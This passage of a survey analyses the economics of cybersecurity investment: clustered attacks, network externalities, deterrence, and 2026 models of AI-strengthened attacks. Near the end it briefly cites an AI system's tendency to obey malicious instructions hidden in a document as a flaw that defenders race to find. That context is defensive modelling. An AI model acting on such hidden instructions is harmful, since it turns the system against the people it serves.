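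No simple formula gives M, so Callegaro and colleagues calculate it numerically for a grid of dates, attack rates and stocks. In their example, each breach causes a loss of $10,000 and the vulnerability is 65%. The firm would expect to lose $395,000 in the year without investment, and the best policy reduces this to $142,000. The static formula gives a lower figure, about $63,000, but it assumes all the protection is in place before the first attack.

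They then compare the best policy with simpler ones. Compared with choosing a single spending rate for the whole year, the gain from full flexibility is 15% of the net benefit for a firm that starts with little protection and 2.6% for one that starts with a lot. Two other comparisons involve firms that start with no protection and wrongly believe that attacks follow a Poisson process.

| Simpler policy | Gain from the best policy |
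| --- | --- |
| Best constant spending rate | 2.6% to 15% |
| Plan for Poisson attacks at 27 a year | 7.6% to 11.4% |
| Plan for Poisson attacks at about 61 a year | 0.04% to 0.6% |

The firm that plans for 27 attacks knows the base rate but overlooks the attacks that other attacks trigger, so it expects fewer than half of the attacks that occur. The firm that plans for 61 has the right average but ignores clustering, and it loses almost nothing. It can still vary its spending over the year, and it spends heavily early on, but it never reacts to an attack. Most of the 15% therefore seems to come from spending early, and very little from responding to clusters.

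An attack that raises the attack rate from 27 to 36 adds only 1.5 expected attacks to a year that would have about 61 anyway. The protection a firm buys in response takes time to build and outlasts the cluster of attacks by years. Even if the firm could rent protection by the day and adjust it quickly at no extra cost, following every rise and fall in the attack rate would save only about 1% of its total cost.

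According to Maryland Smith Research, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou advise executives to keep the static model and update the attack probability, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as threats change. Callegaro and colleagues' results support this advice if the firm updates its forecast of the average attack rate over the coming year. A firm that used the rate at the peak of a cluster would spend too much on security.

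The firm spends early partly because the horizon is only one year. At the end of the year, protection that cost $50,000 is valued at only about $7,100 (√50, in thousands of dollars), and another dollar of protection is worth more than a dollar only if the firm has less than $250 of it left. The firm therefore stops investing near the end of the year, while the constant policy forces it to continue. A firm that expects to be in business next year would have less reason to stop, so a constant policy would probably serve it better than the 15% suggests.

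Callegaro and colleagues assumed their parameters, so none of the percentages comes from a real firm. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal security investment under clustered cyber-attacks*, a set of lecture slides by Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2026), still lists calibration to real data as a next step. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) explains that standard statistical methods can estimate a Hawkes process in principle, but sufficiently detailed data on cyberattacks are hard to get.

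The slides cite Boumezoued and colleagues for the cluster parameters. The assumed ratio of 0.6 matches their estimate without outside causes, but the effect of an attack fades much more slowly in the slides than in the Hackmageddon data. There it fades at a rate of 1.5 to 1.9 per day, so half of it is gone within about eleven hours, compared with 17 days in the slides. Those data combine attacks on thousands of organisations, and clusters at a single firm may last longer. If they are as short as in the worldwide data, a firm could do little more than disconnect a few machines before the cluster had passed, and its yearly budget should depend even less on the latest attack.

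## When other agents' security determines the attack rate

In a network, an agent's attack rate depends partly on how well other agents protect themselves. Malware that infects one computer can send itself to everyone in the owner's address book, so anyone who installs protection also spares their contacts some attacks. Each agent's best investment depends on everyone else's, so the attack rate and the investments have to be worked out together.

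### Direct and indirect attacks

In La's model, each agent has d neighbours, and d can differ between agents. Attackers launch a direct attack on an agent with probability τ, and it succeeds with the usual infection probability p(a). An infected agent may then unwittingly attack each of its neighbours. If an agent expects e of these indirect attacks from each neighbour, its attack rate is

r = τ + d·e

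and its expected cost is (τ + d·e)·L·p(a) + a. This is the original cost function with a new expression for r. Losses are additive, and protection works equally well against direct and indirect attacks.

Finding e is difficult because how far an infection travels depends on the exact layout of the network, which is hard to know. La avoids the problem by noting that every chain of indirect attacks starts with the victim of a direct attack infecting its own neighbours. The number of these first steps is proportional to the average of d·p(a) over all agents. La assumes that e rises with this average and, in the simplest case, is proportional to it. Well-connected agents count for more in the average because they pass on more attacks.

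La also assumes so many agents that no single one noticeably changes e. Each agent therefore takes r as given and chooses its best response, I(r). The network is in equilibrium when these best responses produce exactly the attack rates that the agents are responding to.

Suppose every firm in a network is like the example firm, with a loss of $50,000 per infection and the exponential protection curve. Each expects one direct attack a year and has four neighbours, and e = 0.5·d·p, or 2p. The attack rate is then r = 1 + 8p, which is nine attacks a year if nobody invests. But a firm that makes its best response has an infection probability of 0.2/r, so

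r = 1 + 1.6/r

The only positive solution is about 1.86 attacks a year. Each firm spends $22,300, and one attack in nine succeeds.

The firms could find this point by trial and error. In the following table, they start with no protection, and in each round they all respond to the attack rate that the previous round's investments produced.

| Round | Attacks each firm expects | Best investment | Infection probability |
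| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | $38,100 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.18 | $17,700 | 17% |
| 3 | 2.36 | $24,700 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 1.68 | $21,300 | 12% |
| Equilibrium | 1.86 | $22,300 | 11% |

The firms overreact at first because each one prepares for nine attacks without considering that the others are doing the same. After that, the swings get smaller.

A firm with no neighbours would face one attack a year and spend $16,100. The neighbours' insecurity therefore costs each firm an extra $6,200 for protection but, on the exponential curve, causes no additional infections.

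### Why there is only one equilibrium

La's proof that the equilibrium is unique works for any mix of well-connected and poorly connected agents. Suppose there were two equilibria, and e, the expected number of indirect attacks per neighbour, were lower in the first. Every agent would then face a lower attack rate there, and since fewer attacks never justify stronger protection, no agent would have a lower infection probability. But agents that are at least as easy to infect pass on at least as many attacks, so e could not be lower in the first equilibrium. Both equilibria must therefore have the same e, and because each agent has a single best response to its attack rate, they must also have the same investments.

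At least one equilibrium exists because best responses change continuously with e. As e rises, the indirect attacks that the agents would actually cause stay the same or fall, so at some point they equal e.

The proof relies on p*(r) never rising with r, which can fail if losses saturate.

### What each firm leaves out of its calculation

In the four-neighbour equilibrium, the last dollar a firm spends on security saves the firm itself a dollar and saves other firms about 46 cents more, because a better-protected firm passes on fewer infections. This benefit to others is an externality, and a firm that ignores it spends too little. Protection also gives other firms less reason to buy their own, so some free-ride on their neighbours' spending. La proves that agents always face at least as many indirect attacks in equilibrium as they would if someone chose all investments to minimise total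 cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same externality to AI agents in finance and bases a theorem about underinvestment on it.

To minimise total cost in the example, each firm would have to spend about $24,700.

| | Equilibrium | Lowest total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment per firm | $22,300 | $24,700 |
| Attacks per year | 1.86 | 1.68 |
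| Infections per year | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Cost per firm, including losses | $32,300 | $31,800 |

Infections would fall by almost 30%, but each firm would be only about $500 better off, because it would spend most of the savings from fewer infections on additional protection. The loss from underinvestment grows with the number of neighbours. With twenty neighbours, each firm loses about $1,200 a year, and on this curve the loss never exceeds about $1,530.

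La also derives a charge that would lead selfish agents to make the best choice for everyone. If e is proportional to the neighbours' average infection probability, each agent should pay an amount equal to its own losses from indirect attacks. If e is proportional to that probability raised to the power b, the charge is b times those losses, because b determines how strongly each agent's security affects others. In the example b is 1, so a firm pays $50,000 whenever a neighbour infects it. This doubles what each indirect attack costs the firm, so it spends $24,700 on security. It then expects to pay about $2,900 a year in charges, which is more than the $500 it gains, so firms would welcome the scheme only if they got the money back in a way that did not depend on their own infections.

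Charging the victims of infection works because a firm that is twice as likely to catch an infection from a neighbour is also twice as likely to pass one on, and a firm with twice as many neighbours catches and passes on twice as many infections. But La assumes that every agent loses the same amount from an infection. A home user who hardly notices that their computer is sending out malware has small losses, so they would pay a small charge however much damage the computer did to others.

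### Who invests, and who their neighbours are

Agents with more neighbours face more attacks, so in equilibrium they never invest less than agents with fewer. If protection is all or nothing, this produces a threshold. In the model in *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (La, 2015), agents choose between protecting themselves, buying insurance and doing nothing. Every agent with more neighbours than the threshold protects itself, no agent with fewer does, and agents exactly at the threshold may make different choices. In the paper's numerical example, protection costs 300 and lowers the expected loss per attack from 100 to 10, so an agent that cannot buy insurance should protect itself if it expects more than 3.3 attacks.

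More agents protect themselves if infections travel further or neighbours are more likely to pass them on, but never more than would be best for the whole network. La also shows that, when protection costs at least as much as it would save on direct attacks alone, the total cost in equilibrium is at most the lowest possible cost multiplied by the number of attacks, including the original one, to which each direct attack would lead if nobody had protection. Suppose all agents have four neighbours, unprotected agents always succumb, and an infection passes to each neighbour with a probability of one half but dies out after two steps. Each direct attack then leads to six attacks in total, so selfish choices can raise costs to at most six times the minimum.

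Adding connections to a network can make one agent safer while making a large outbreak more likely. If an agent's neighbours gain connections while its own number stays the same, La proves that it faces no more attacks than before, because its neighbours now invest more in security, so it can spend less. But in La's simulations with all-or-nothing protection, the chance that a single infection spreads through much of the network generally rises with the average number of neighbours, even though more agents protect themselves. La suspects that this is because the threshold for protection rises too, so that agents with a moderate number of neighbours stop protecting themselves once the best-connected agents are protected, and they now have more connections through which to spread an infection.

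The number of indirect attacks also depends on whether agents with similar numbers of neighbours are linked to each other. In social networks, people with many contacts tend to know other people with many contacts, while on the Internet well-connected nodes mostly link to poorly connected ones. La finds that links between similar agents increase the total number of indirect attacks if χ, the elasticity of the infection probability with respect to attacks, is below 1. Well-connected agents are then infected more often than others, so links between them concentrate attacks on agents that already face many. Such an agent raises its protection only slightly in response to an additional attack, while an agent with few neighbours lowers its protection considerably when it faces one attack fewer. For the usual curves, this difference outweighs the larger number of neighbours that each well-connected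 agent can infect.

In La's simulations, agents have up to 20 neighbours and protection follows a version of Gordon and Loeb's first family. Raising the risk posed by well-connected agents' neighbours from below average to above average increases indirect attacks by 9% when β = 1 and by 17% when β = 9. The 17% is probably too high. At the upper end of La's assumed range, a neighbour of an agent with 20 connections is about 2.5 times as dangerous as a neighbour of an agent with one. But when β = 9, even an agent that faces twenty times as many attacks as another suffers only about 1.35 times as many infections, so no pattern of links could create a difference that large.

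On the exponential curve, where χ is 1, who is linked to whom should not matter as long as all agents are above the investment threshold. If χ were above 1, links between similar agents would reduce the number of attacks, but χ cannot exceed 1 when protection is log-convex.

### Agents that can lose only once

*A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models the spread of an infection explicitly. An agent either buys protection at a fixed cost c or does not, and it loses L if it becomes infected, no matter how often or by whom. An unprotected agent catches the infection directly with probability p⁺ and from each infected neighbour with probability q⁺. For protected agents, these probabilities are p⁻ and q⁻. The network is large and random, with an average of d neighbours per agent.

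Let h be the probability that a neighbour is infected, leaving aside infections it may have caught from the agent itself. An unprotected agent stays healthy if it escapes direct infection, which has probability 1 − p⁺, and if no neighbour infects it. The number of neighbours that would infect it is random with an average of d·q⁺·h, and the chance that there are none is exp(−d·q⁺·h). The same reasoning applies to protected agents and to the neighbours themselves. If a share s of agents buys protection, h must therefore satisfy

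h = 1 − s·(1 − p⁻)·exp(−d·q⁻·h) − (1 − s)·(1 − p⁺)·exp(−d·q⁺·h)

This is a fixed-point equation in h, which appears on both sides because each neighbour may have caught the infection from its own neighbours. More protection lowers h.

If agents are risk-neutral, they buy protection when the loss times the reduction in risk exceeds the cost:

L·[(1 − p⁻)·exp(−d·q⁻·h) − (1 − p⁺)·exp(−d·q⁺·h)] > c

In equilibrium, the share of agents who gain from buying protection must equal the share s that produced h. The left-hand side is the most an agent would pay for protection, and it can rise or fall as others buy.

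Lelarge explains this by separating two effects. Protection always makes others safer, but it may increase or reduce the benefit they would get from buying it themselves. The next table shows what an agent would pay in a network where L is $50,000, agents have ten neighbours on average, p⁺ is 1% and q⁺ is 50%. Protected agents cannot catch the infection directly. Strong protection also stops all infections from neighbours, while under weak protection each infected neighbour passes the infection on with a probability of 10%. Lelarge uses the same values, except for the loss, to illustrate the two cases.

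| Share already protected | Most an agent would pay for strong protection | Most an agent would pay for weak protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $49,700 | $18,200 |
| 25% | $48,700 | $20,000 |
| 50% | $44,700 | $22,400 |
| 75% | $19,900 | $25,600 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $26,600 |
| 99% | $530 | $11,600 |
| 100% | $500 | $500 |

Strong protection is worth less to an agent when others have it, because there is less infection left to avoid. At a price of $22,000, about 74% of agents buy it. The other 26% have a 44% chance of infection, so they also expect to lose $22,000, the same amount each agent would pay if the whole network bought protection. If 82% bought it, the risk for the rest would fall to about 7% and the average cost to $18,700. But an unprotected agent would then expect to lose only about $3,600, so no agent would want to be one of the additional buyers.

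### Weak protection and critical mass

An agent with weak protection will probably still catch the infection if most of its neighbours are unprotected. As more neighbours buy protection, the agent becomes more likely to stay healthy, which makes its own protection more useful. In the table, this effect dominates until almost 90% of agents have bought protection. After that, so little infection is left that free-riding becomes attractive again.

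At a price of $22,000, nobody buys weak protection if nobody else has it, because it is worth only $18,200 to the first buyer. But if about 96% of agents have it, they have no reason to give it up, so the network can settle at either point. The critical mass is about 46%. Below that share, agents give up protection until none have it, and above it, more agents buy protection until the share reaches 96%. When nobody has protection, each agent loses $49,700 on average, compared with a total cost of $30,500 at the higher equilibrium.

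A temporary price cut could get the network past the critical mass. At $18,000, the first agent has a reason to buy protection, then the next one does, until about 98% of agents have it. The price could then return to $22,000, and almost all of them would keep their protection. Lelarge describes the same jump when the price falls gradually, with demand going suddenly from zero to a large share of the network. Insurance might also get the network past the critical mass.

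Agents in real networks differ in how much they could lose. Lelarge shows that a critical mass can still exist, provided that the first purchases make protection more useful to others and that at least one of three conditions holds: no agent would buy protection if nobody else did, its usefulness rises steeply at first, or many agents have potential losses close to the highest. Agents can underinvest even without a critical mass. Lelarge proves that a planner would always protect a larger share of agents than the market does, whether other agents' purchases strengthen or weaken an agent's reasons to buy.

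Lelarge and Bolot also find that better technology can reduce the number of buyers. At $22,000, weak protection can reach 96% of the network and strong protection only 74%, because agents have to pool their efforts unless the product is good enough to let some of them free-ride. The lower share is not a concern here, since the average cost falls from $30,500 to $22,000. Regulators could therefore favor the worse product if they judged a network's security by how many members had bought protection.

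Lelarge and Bolot use the term "weak protection" for a more extreme case, in which protection does nothing against infected neighbours, so q⁻ equals q⁺. A filter that blocks outside attackers but trusts every message from a business partner comes close to this. Writing q for the common value, the most that an agent would pay is

L·(p⁺ − p⁻)·exp(−d·q·h)

The last factor, the chance that no neighbour infects the agent, never falls as others buy protection. Over a range of prices, there are therefore two stable outcomes, in which either everyone has protection or nobody does. Kunreuther and Heal had already found these two outcomes for a pair of agents. With the numbers above, a lone buyer would pay at most about $3.50, while an agent in a fully protected network would pay up to $500. If the product costs $100, the agents may all end up buying it or all end up losing almost $50,000.

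The good outcome is more fragile than Lelarge and Bolot suggest, because agents can rely on it only if practically everyone has protection. Lelarge and Bolot state that h = 0 is the only solution when everyone has protection and p⁻ is zero, but the equation has a second solution, with h at about 99%, because d·q is above 1 here. If even a small share of a large network remains unprotected, some of these agents will catch the infection directly, and it will then spread through the protected agents as if they had no protection.

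### How losses add up decides the number of equilibria

La's model has one equilibrium and Lelarge and Bolot's can have several. The all-or-nothing choice does not explain this, because La's 2015 model has one too, and there the share of agents who protect themselves is still the same in every equilibrium. The difference comes from how losses add up. If each infection in Lelarge and Bolot's network cost L again, the expected benefit of protection would be

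L·[(p⁺ − p⁻) + d·h·(q⁺ − q⁻)]

Since more protection lowers h, other agents' purchases could only reduce this benefit or leave it unchanged, even if protection were weak, so there would be no critical mass. Other agents' purchases can make protection more attractive only when losses saturate, because an agent then gains nothing from stopping one infection if another gets through.

Saturating losses can likewise produce two equilibria in La's network. The earlier example firm, with a one-off loss of $50,000, stops spending on security above 12.3 attacks a year. With four neighbours it never faces more than nine, so there is still only one equilibrium. With six neighbours and the same formula for e, the attack rate is 1 + 18p. In one equilibrium, each firm spends about $23,500 and faces 2.7 attacks a year, at a total cost of about $34,900 including expected losses. In the other, every firm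 spends nothing, faces 19 attacks a year and is almost certain to lose $50,000, but none can improve its position by investing alone.

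## When attackers respond to protection

In the network models, attackers launch the same number of direct attacks no matter how well their targets protect themselves. Criminals who attack for profit have reason to be more selective. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, mention a click fraud that raised about $14 million from four million infected computers. That is $3.50 per computer, so protection that made each infection a few dollars more expensive could have made the scheme unprofitable.

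A firm that faces such attackers has an attack rate that depends on its own investment, and its expected cost becomes

C(a) = r(a)·L·p(a) + a

The stopping rule then has two terms instead of one:

−r·L·p′(a) − r′(a)·L·p(a) = 1

The term on the left is the benefit of making each attack less likely to succeed. The new term is the benefit of facing fewer attacks, which is positive if r′(a) is negative. If attackers respond with weaker attacks instead of fewer, the firm gains similarly, because each attack becomes less likely to succeed.

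### Deterrence

A firm deters attackers by investing enough that attacking it is no longer profitable. If an attack costs the attacker $200 and earns $20,000 when it succeeds, attacking is profitable only while the infection probability is above 1%. The example firm with the exponential curve and a loss of $50,000 per infection must spend $46,100 to lower its infection probability to 1%.

If the firm would otherwise face five attacks a year, deterrence costs $46,100, more than the $42,200 total for the ordinary best response, which includes the remaining expected loss. Above 7.4 attacks a year, deterrence is cheaper. At that threshold, the firm's spending jumps from $36,100 to $46,100, and its expected infections drop from 0.2 a year to zero. Its spending then stays at $46,100, however many attackers there are. At a hundred potential attacks a year, that is $16,000 less than it would spend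 against attackers who never give up.

The firm cannot find this solution with the stopping rule, because the attack rate stays the same until it invests $46,100 and then drops straight to zero. The firm instead has to compare the total cost of deterrence with the total cost of its best alternative.

### Ebel and Mitra's model

Ebel and Mitra adapted their model from one that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied around 1951 to plan weapons deployment. A firm first chooses its protection. An attacker then observes the infection probability p and decides how many times to try. Each attempt costs c, and the attacker gains G if at least one succeeds, in which case the firm loses L once. The attacker stays away if p is no higher than

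1 − exp(−c/G)

which is close to c/G when attempts are cheap. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering p to this level the "price of deterrence".

In one of their examples, L and G are both $100,000 and an attempt costs $10,000, so the attacker gives up once p falls to 9.5%. Protection follows Gordon and Loeb's second family, v^(αa + 1), with α = 0.0001 per dollar. For a firm with an initial vulnerability of 79%, the formulas give the following results.

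| Investment | Infection probability per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 79% | 1.8 | 94% | $93,600 |
| $19,400 | 50% | 2.8 | 86% | $105,000 |
| $50,900 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | $114,100 |
| $70,500 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | $108,900 |
| $89,800 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $89,800 |

The first $19,400 achieves little because the attacker tries more often to make up for the lower chance of success. Attempts peak at 3.7, which is 37% of the ten attempts the possible gain could pay for. Ebel and Mitra prove that this share is the same for any G and c. After the peak, more protection discourages the attacker, and the last $19,300 removes a 38% chance of a breach. Returns therefore increase as the firm approaches deterrence, and stopping halfway is the worst choice in the table.

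Partial protection can raise the firm's total cost, because the expected loss may fall by less than the firm spends. Ebel and Mitra instead suggest that it can raise the expected loss itself, since it may tempt the attacker to try harder. This contradicts their own formula, in which more protection always lowers the chance of a breach, despite the extra attempts.

They show that the best decision is always one of three types:

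- "All in": the firm pays the price of deterrence.
- "Some": it invests but accepts that attacks will continue.
- "None": it invests nothing.

Deterrence is always best when the initial vulnerability is below a threshold, about 52% in the example. Above it, the firm has to compare deterrence with investing nothing, or with a smaller investment if the total cost has a local minimum there. The next table compares the options for the same example, where partial investment is never best. The last column gives the best investment in Gordon and Loeb's model, in which the firm faces exactly one attack whatever it spends.

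| Initial vulnerability | Price of deterrence | Expected loss without investment | Best decision | Gordon and Loeb's best investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $200 | $5,100 | All in | $3,600 |
| 30% | $9,500 | $72,000 | All in | $10,700 |
| 50% | $23,900 | $85,600 | All in | $17,900 |
| 70% | $55,900 | $91,700 | All in | $25,700 |
| 79% | $89,800 | $93,600 | All in | $26,400 |
| 85% | $134,700 | $94,700 | None | $19,900 |

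Once vulnerability reaches just under 80%, deterring attackers costs more than the expected loss, and the best investment drops from about $93,700 to zero. Two firms whose vulnerability differs by one percentage point can therefore both be right to set completely different security budgets.

Just before the drop, the firm spends its entire expected loss, far above the 37% ceiling. Deterrence removes that whole loss, so it is worth spending any amount up to it. The ceiling does not apply because it assumes a fixed attack rate and a log-convex infection probability. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) use log-convex curves for a single attempt, but the chance of a breach after the attacker has responded falls to zero at a finite investment, which no log-convex curve can do. They note that the relevant expected loss takes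 the attacker's reaction into account. If attempts cost little compared with the gain, an unprotected firm is almost certain to suffer a breach, so this expected loss, and therefore the most a firm should spend, can come arbitrarily close to L.

The general finding that Gordon and Loeb's model gives too low a level of spending holds in this example for vulnerabilities between about 35% and 80%. Below 35%, deterring attackers never costs more than the best investment in Gordon and Loeb's model. Between 80% and about 89%, the firm should spend nothing, but the best investment in Gordon and Loeb's model is still up to about $26,000. Above 89%, the best investment is zero in both models.

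In a second example, partial investment is sometimes the best choice. The firm again stands to lose $100,000, but the attacker gains only $70,000, an attempt costs $3,500, and protection follows Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1.1. The best decision changes from "all in" to "none" at a vulnerability of about 65%, and from "none" to "some" at about 92%. The partial investment is at most about $620, so even this firm either deters the attacker or invests little or nothing.

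Deterrence also depends on knowing the attacker's gain and costs. Suppose the firm with a vulnerability of 79% spends $89,800 to deter an attacker it thinks would gain $100,000. If the true gain is $200,000, the attacker will try anyway and have a 50% chance of success. The firm would have spent almost as much on protection as a successful attack would cost it, and would still expect to lose another $50,000. Ebel and Mitra point out that both sides may try to exploit this by spreading false estimates of what they stand to gain or lose.

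### Deterring attacks or diverting them

Ebel and Mitra's attacker has only one possible target. When there are many targets, an attacker who gives up on one firm may stop attacking altogether or may move to another firm. The first firm is equally safe in both cases, but other firms become safer if the attacker stops and less safe if the attacker moves on.

Pym and colleagues study deterrence when attackers know how vulnerable firms are on average but cannot see how well any individual firm is protected. Attackers choose targets at random, and the first to break into a firm takes the whole reward, so each attacker's expected reward falls as the number of attacks rises. New attackers join until the expected reward equals the cost of an attack. When one firm invests more in security, attacking becomes slightly less profitable, so every firm faces fewer attacks. As with infections in a network,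 this positive externality leads firms to spend too little.

The loss can be large. In Pym and colleagues' example, an attack costs the attacker 1% of the reward for a breach. If one unit of money is $5,000, their firms resemble the example firm with a one-off loss of $50,000, except that only 10% of attacks on them would succeed without protection.

| | Each firm decides alone | All firms deter together |
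| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment per firm | $21,800 | $23,000 |
| Attacks per firm | 23 | 0 |
| Chance of a breach | 23% | 0% |
| Total cost per firm | $33,200 | $23,000 |

If every firm spent another $1,200, each would save about $10,000. No firm does so alone, because in a large population its own investment has almost no effect on the average vulnerability that attackers respond to. Pym and colleagues put the saving at about 25%, although their formulas give about 30%, and they see it as an argument for compulsory minimum investment. The result depends on attackers competing for a limited reward. Pym and colleagues acknowledge that competition would not limit the number of attacks if each successful attacker earned the same amount however many others there were.

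Protection diverts attacks to other firms only if attackers can see which firms are well protected. Suppose there are many copies of the example firm, now with additive losses, and they face an average of ten attacks a year each. The total number of attacks is fixed, and attackers divide them among the firms in proportion to each firm's infection probability. A firm that lowers its infection probability by 1% then also faces 1% fewer attacks, so both terms in the new stopping rule are equal. Each firm spends $46,100, compared with $39,100 if its attack rate were fixed.

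But the attacks that one firm avoids go to the others, so each firm's investment imposes a negative externality on the rest. When all of them spend $46,100, each still faces ten attacks a year. Expected infections per firm fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, which saves $5,000, but the additional protection costs $6,900, so each firm is about $1,900 worse off.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, described how household precautions can divert burglars to other homes and deter burglary in general. People acting alone may consider the benefit of diverting thieves, but they do not consider the drop in theft that everyone enjoys when burglary becomes less profitable. They may therefore take too many precautions or too few. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* links the effect of a precaution to whether criminals can see it. Barbed wire and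 deadbolts may send thieves to unprotected homes. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, does not make its owner's car any less likely to be stolen, so any general fall in car theft it causes benefits others.

The usual claim that firms in networks underinvest in security is weaker when attackers choose their targets. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) shows that agents then have an additional reason to overinvest, because their spending shifts the attack to other parts of the network. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) likewise argues that the presumption of underinvestment is doubtful when adversaries attack the least protected agents.

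Most protection probably prevents some attacks and diverts others to different targets. Pym and colleagues count the profit an attacker could make elsewhere as part of the cost of an attack. By that measure, a firm surrounded by easy targets can deter attackers cheaply, but mainly by diverting them to those targets. As its neighbours improve their security, attackers have less to gain elsewhere, and the firm must spend more to deter them.

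### When AI strengthens attacks and erodes defences

Two theoretical models from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. Neither estimates its parameters from attack data, so the numbers that follow illustrate how the models work and do not predict real spending.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets an attacker and a firm each choose how much AI to deploy. If x is the attacker's AI and y the firm's, the chance of a breach is

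p = v·h(x) / [v·h(x) + (1 − v)·(1 + δ(x)·s·y)]

In this model, v is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI. The function h(x) starts at 1 and rises with x, because AI makes attacks stronger even against a firm without AI defences. The function δ(x) measures how well the firm's AI works. It falls as x rises, because attackers use AI to find ways around the firm's defences. The constant s is the amount of useful information about attacks that the firm's systems collect.

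If a breach costs the firm L and each unit of its AI costs k_y, its best response is

y = [√(v·(1 − v)·h·δ·s·L/k_y) − v·h − (1 − v)] / [(1 − v)·δ·s]

or zero if this is negative. As long as the firm invests, the remaining chance of a breach is

√(v·k_y·h / (L·(1 − v)·δ·s))

This rises with h/δ, so a firm that always makes its best response still becomes less secure as attackers deploy more AI.

Bono says the firm's best response always increases with the attacker's AI, but the formula does not support this. In the following example, v is 20%, L is $100,000, a unit of defensive AI costs $1,000 and s is 1. Attack strength h is √(1 + x), and the effectiveness of the firm's AI is δ = 1/(1 + x), a form Bono also uses.

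| Attacker's AI, x | Attack strength, h | Effectiveness of the firm's AI, δ | Firm's best investment | Chance of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | $3,800 | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | $8,100 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 11% | $10,200 | 26% |
| 15 | 4 | 6% | $8,000 | 40% |
| 24 | 5 | 4% | $0 | 56% |

As its security tools become less effective, the firm first buys more of them to compensate. When they work badly enough, it cuts its spending, and eventually it stops spending altogether. Hausken's contest model gave the same pattern for overwhelming attacks, and in both cases the loss has an upper limit.

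The attacker's choice also depends on the firm's. The more AI a firm deploys, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it, so moderate defensive spending can lead the attacker to spend more. Heavy defensive spending eventually makes attacks so unproductive that the attacker cuts back. Bono proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest if √(h/δ) rises at a decreasing rate, as it does in the example.

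Bono also argues on economic grounds that firms will spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to others, and too little on sharing warnings about attacks, which helps everyone. The formal model does not prove this, since it has only one firm, but it does show how valuable shared warnings can be within a firm. If a firm has to divide a fixed capacity to process warnings among ten separate systems, the attacker's initial advantage is ten times as large as with one system. The number of systems makes no difference if every warning from one system also improves detection on the other nine.

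### Finding flaws or repairing the damage

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats protection as a race to find flaws in an AI system, such as a tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. If the number of possible attacks is finite, steady testing and lasting repairs will eventually stop them all. But if longer conversations and new tools keep adding attacks, some may remain possible at any given time. The defender may then prefer to make searching for them unprofitable.

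The defender finds flaws at a rate m and, if the attacker finds one first, repairs the damage at a rate μ. The attacker sees both rates before deciding how hard to search, and gives up if

m·μ ≥ θ, where θ = G·ρ/c

G is the attacker's gain per unit of time that a flaw stays usable, ρ is the rate at which a unit of effort finds flaws, and c is the cost of that effort. Faster repair can replace faster discovery because it gives the attacker less time to profit.

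The defender starts with rates m₀ and μ₀ and can raise them at a price of κ per unit of discovery and η per unit of repair. Each unit of time under compromise costs it ℓ. With u = √(m·μ/θ), the marginal benefits of discovery and repair while attacks continue are

b = ℓ·u/(2·m·μ)  and  e = (ℓ/μ²)·(1 − u/2)

If the initial rates already deter the attacker, the defender buys nothing more. Otherwise the best decision depends on the two prices. The last column uses the paper's main values (ℓ = 8, θ = 4 and both initial rates equal to 1) and a discovery price of 1.5.

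| Best decision | Condition | Price of repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deter the attacker | κ ≤ ℓ/(2θ) or η ≤ ℓ·m₀²/(2θ²) | Up to 0.25 |
| Fund repair only | No deterrence; η = e at the chosen μ, and κ ≥ b with m = m₀ | 0.25 to 1.69 |
| Fund both | No deterrence; κ = b and η = e, with both rates above their initial levels | 1.69 to 5.33 |
| Fund discovery only | No deterrence; κ = b at the chosen m, and η ≥ e with μ = μ₀ | 5.33 or more |
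| Fund neither | κ ≥ b and η ≥ e at the initial rates | Never |

With these values, the defender funds at least one of discovery and repair unless discovery costs at least 2 and repair costs at least 6. If it chooses deterrence, it may fund discovery, repair or both, whichever reaches θ most cheaply.

When the defender funds both discovery and repair but attacks continue, cheaper repair shortens each compromise without making one less likely. The defender buys more repair and less discovery, so the chance of compromise in the example stays at one third. A company that judged its security team only by the number of incidents would miss this improvement.

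Majumdar and Chavan also vary the cost of attacking, with discovery priced at 0.6 and repair at 1.2.

| Cost of attacking, c | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Additional spending | Chance of compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 | 1 | 2.40 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 1.68 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 2.58 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

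If attacking costs 4 or more, the initial defences are enough and the defender spends nothing further. As the cost of attacking falls from 4 to 0.6, the defender spends more and more to keep the attacker away. Below 0.6, deterrence is too expensive, so the defender accepts that some attacks will succeed and spends mainly on ending those compromises quickly.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that their defender's total cost is convex, so partial protection already brings much of the benefit of deterrence, and the defender can reduce protection gradually. Spending therefore does not jump at 0.6, whereas in Ebel and Mitra's model it jumps when a firm gives up on deterrence.

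## How cyber-insurance changes the best response

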